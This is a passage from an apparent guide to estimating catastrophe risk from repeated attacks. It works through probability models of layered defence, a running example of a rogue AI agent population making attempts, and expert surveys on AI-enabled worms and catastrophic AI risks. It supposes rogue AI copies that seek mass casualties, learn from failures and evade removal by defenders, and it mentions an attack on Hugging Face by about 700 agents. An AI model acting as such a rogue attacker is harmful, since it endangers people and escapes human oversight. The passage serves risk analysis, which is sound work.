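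Lohn also leaves out two effects that matter for copies of an AI agent. Attackers can share what they learn, and repairs made after one attacker's discovery can stop the others. If copies shared everything and each discovery led to repairs everywhere, the copies would behave like one attacker running campaigns one after another, and the same total number of tries would give about the same risk. But if copies shared everything and defenders made no repairs, the copies would get through 15 layers after about 300 tries, however many of them the defenders caught.

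Lohn has since sounded less confident about layered defence. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an opinion piece in which Lohn warns that layered defence may break down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale. The warning concerns assumptions that the mathematics can't settle. The model also estimates the chance of a breach, not of a catastrophe, and a breach that kills nobody is at most one step in an attempt to cause mass deaths.

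### The running example with all the adjustments

The running example can be extended in the same way, by following a campaign from one attempt to the next. An analyst first lists the possible answers to whatever all the attempts have in common, such as whether the method can work, and gives each answer a probability w. For each answer, the analyst multiplies the chance of success on every attempt by the chance that the campaign gets that far, and adds up the results:

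P(at least one success) = Σ w × (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + ...)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of success on each attempt, given that the earlier ones failed. The chance of reaching the first attempt, r₁, is 1. The chance of reaching each later attempt is the chance of reaching the one before it, multiplied by (1 − p)(1 − c), because the campaign continues only if that earlier attempt fails and no crackdown follows.

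Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attackers' method can work. If it can, p starts at 5% and learning raises it by 2% of its value per attempt. Each failure has a 5% chance of leading to the removal of the whole population. With a workable method, the first attempt adds 5 percentage points to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The second has a 90% chance of taking place and a 5.1% chance of success if it does, so it adds 4.6 points. The third adds 4.2. Over 100 attempts the total is 56%, and multiplying by the 10% chance that the method can work gives a cumulative probability of 5.6%.

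The table gives the results for every combination. In the rows without a shared cause, p starts at 0.5%. The last column gives the results if a failure has only a 1% chance of leading to a crackdown.

| Adjustments to the running example | Crackdown chance 5% | Crackdown chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 39% | 39% |
| Shared cause | 10% | 10% |
| Learning | 79% | 79% |
| Shared cause and learning | 10% | 10% |
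| Crackdown | 9% | 26% |
| Shared cause and crackdown | 5% | 8% |
| Learning and crackdown | 13% | 48% |
| All three | 6% | 9% |

Learning has a large effect only when nothing else limits the attackers. On its own it doubles the cumulative probability, but it adds only about four percentage points when each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign. With a shared cause it adds almost nothing, because a workable method would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts anyway and an unworkable one never will. An analyst who combined the separate effects by dividing the 39% by four for the shared cause and then doubling it for learning would get 20%, but the probability can't exceed 10% when the method has only a 10% chance of working.

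The crackdown chance matters most when attackers learn and do not share a fatal weakness. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the probability in that case from 13% to 48%, because many more campaigns last long enough for p to grow. In practice, 5% and 1% would be hard to tell apart. The chance that defenders never remove the population after any of 20 failed attempts is 36% if c is 5% and 82% if c is 1%, so such a record would be quite likely under either value.

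With all three adjustments included, some inputs affect the estimate much more than others. The next table shows how the 6% estimate changes as each input varies on its own.

| Input and its starting value | Less dangerous value | More dangerous value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the method can work (10%) | 1%: result 0.6% | 50%: result 28% |
| Chance of success on the first attempt, if the method works (5%) | 1%: result 2% | 20%: result 8% |
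| Crackdown chance after each failure (5%) | 20%: result 2% | 1%: result 9% |
| Number of attempts (100) | 10: result 4% | 1,000: result 6% |
| Growth in p per attempt (2%) | None: result 5% | 3%: result 6% |

The chance that the method can work matters most, since the cumulative probability of catastrophe is proportional to it. The number of attempts hardly matters above 100, because if the method works, about 98% of campaigns end within 31 attempts, either in a catastrophe or in the attackers' removal. If the attempts were independent, their number would matter as much as p.

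The evidence an analyst should look for therefore depends on how independent the attempts are. Counting likely attempts more precisely is worthwhile if they are close to independent, but if they share a method, it is more useful to investigate whether any attacker of this kind could succeed at all. Specialists can do this by studying the particular obstacles such an attacker would face, without waiting for an attack.

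Whether the method is workable can change during the decade, however. Suppose the population adopts a new model after every 20 attempts, and each model has its own 10% chance of making the method workable. With no learning and a crackdown chance of 5%, this raises the cumulative probability from 5% to just 7%, because only a third of campaigns last until the first change of model. With a crackdown chance of 1%, it rises from 8% to 19%. New models therefore add more risk when defenders are less likely to remove the attackers.

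### Asking experts directly

An analyst could also skip the calculation and ask experts for the final probability. Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both methods on the same problem in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focuses on those that destroy data. Halstead and Righetti measure harm in money, so their figures can't replace those in the running example, but their comparison of the two methods is useful.

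Their model divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the chance that it is able to launch a major worm within a year and the chance that at least one member is willing. They multiply these two chances to get p for that class. The chance of at least one attack is one minus the product of the (1 − p) terms for all five classes, as in the formula for independent attempts. They then multiply that chance by the likely damage from an attack.

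They count only the first major attack, because it would change the chance of later ones, perhaps by prompting better security or inspiring imitators. The chance that at least one member of a class is willing depends on how many members the class has, and in retrospect they would have preferred to estimate that number separately.

Multiplying across the classes can also overstate the risk if they share causes. If each of five classes had a 5% chance of launching an attack, the formula would give a 23% chance that at least one does. But one advance in AI could make several classes capable at once, and if they all depended on that advance, the true figure could be close to 5%.

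Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked directly for the probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest part of the work. The median estimate was 41% among experts and 15% among superforecasters, in both cases at least three times the group's estimate without that advance.

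The two methods roughly agreed on how much AI would increase the risk, but the direct answers depended heavily on which question the survey asked. In the scenario with no advance in AI, the experts' probabilities for a $10 billion attack implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year from the first such attack. When the survey asked about total damage from all worm attacks, the median expert's answers implied about $15 billion a year. For superforecasters, the figures were about $1 billion and $10 billion. The total includes smaller attacks, which could explain some of the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and they found the higher figures implausible. Past attacks suggest about $1 billion a year.

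The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second, and it dated quickly. The median respondents expected AI to reach the required capability between about 2029 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti call those forecasts conservative in light of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. A risk model would also have gone out of date, but an analyst could have replaced the one input that had changed. This is harder to do with an expert's single number because readers can't tell how much it depended on that input.

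In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland reported a much larger survey, which questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

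The experts' average estimate was 21.5% (95% range about 17–26%) for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% (about 15–28%) for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, both estimates fell to 12%. The ranges describe uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, so they could be narrow even if the experts were all wrong in the same direction.

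The 21% is close to the running example's 22% over five years only by coincidence. The running example uses round figures and assumes that a hostile rogue population exists. The experts also considered human attackers, and they defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

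Adding the risks together would be another mistake. The experts gave at least a 10% chance to 18 of the 24 risks, which would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They did not ask the experts about the combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so one attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under both of the headings rated at 21%.

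Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because the questions required detailed knowledge, but specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. The specialists who volunteered may also have been more worried than other experts. These are good reasons not to use the 21% as an estimate of the true risk, although they don't show what the correct figure is.

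One advantage of direct estimates is that they can include possibilities the model leaves out. Halstead and Righetti point out that if experts consistently give higher figures than a model, they may be rejecting its structure and not just its inputs. Adding detail to the model does not always help, because each extra input is another number the analyst has to guess and could use to adjust the result. Halstead and Righetti also cite evidence that when data are scarce, simple models often forecast as well as complex ones or better. This is a reason to leave out adjustments that barely change the result, such as the one for learning when the attackers share a cause of failure.

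The two methods are most useful as checks on each other. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance that rogue AI will cause a mass-casualty catastrophe within ten years, while the model with all three adjustments gives 5.6% if a hostile population exists. Both can be right only if the chance that such a population exists and keeps its aim is about 90%. An expert who thinks 90% is far too high has to lower the 5% estimate or explain why the model's 5.6% is too low.

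### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat an average as a known value, which can distort the result in either direction. In Lohn's example, using the average number of tries ignores the lucky attackers and makes the defences look much too strong. In the running example, using an average p of 0.5% ignores the 90% chance that the method can't work and makes repeated attempts look too dangerous. The safe procedure is to calculate the final probability for each possible value and then average those probabilities.

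Another mistake is to count each copy of an agent as a separate attempt. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 700 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success, but a single joint attempt by 700 agents would have only a 0.5% chance.

Adjusting twice for the same factor, such as survival, is harder to notice because each adjustment looks reasonable by itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rogue population exists and a 10% chance that it wants mass death. Multiplying these by the model's 5.6% gives 0.28%. An analyst who also multiplied by a 50% chance that the population survives the decade would get 0.14%, but the model already includes removal after failed attempts. The extra factor is justified only for other causes of removal, such as routine searches or a loss of funding.

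Finally, people often repeat the result without its conditions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its coverage of the MIT survey by putting the risk from dangerous AI at one in five and mentioning harm that "could kill millions". The full definition, which included financial losses, appeared further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have taken the figure for a forecast of deaths. Without its conditions, the 39% in the running example would likewise look like the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.
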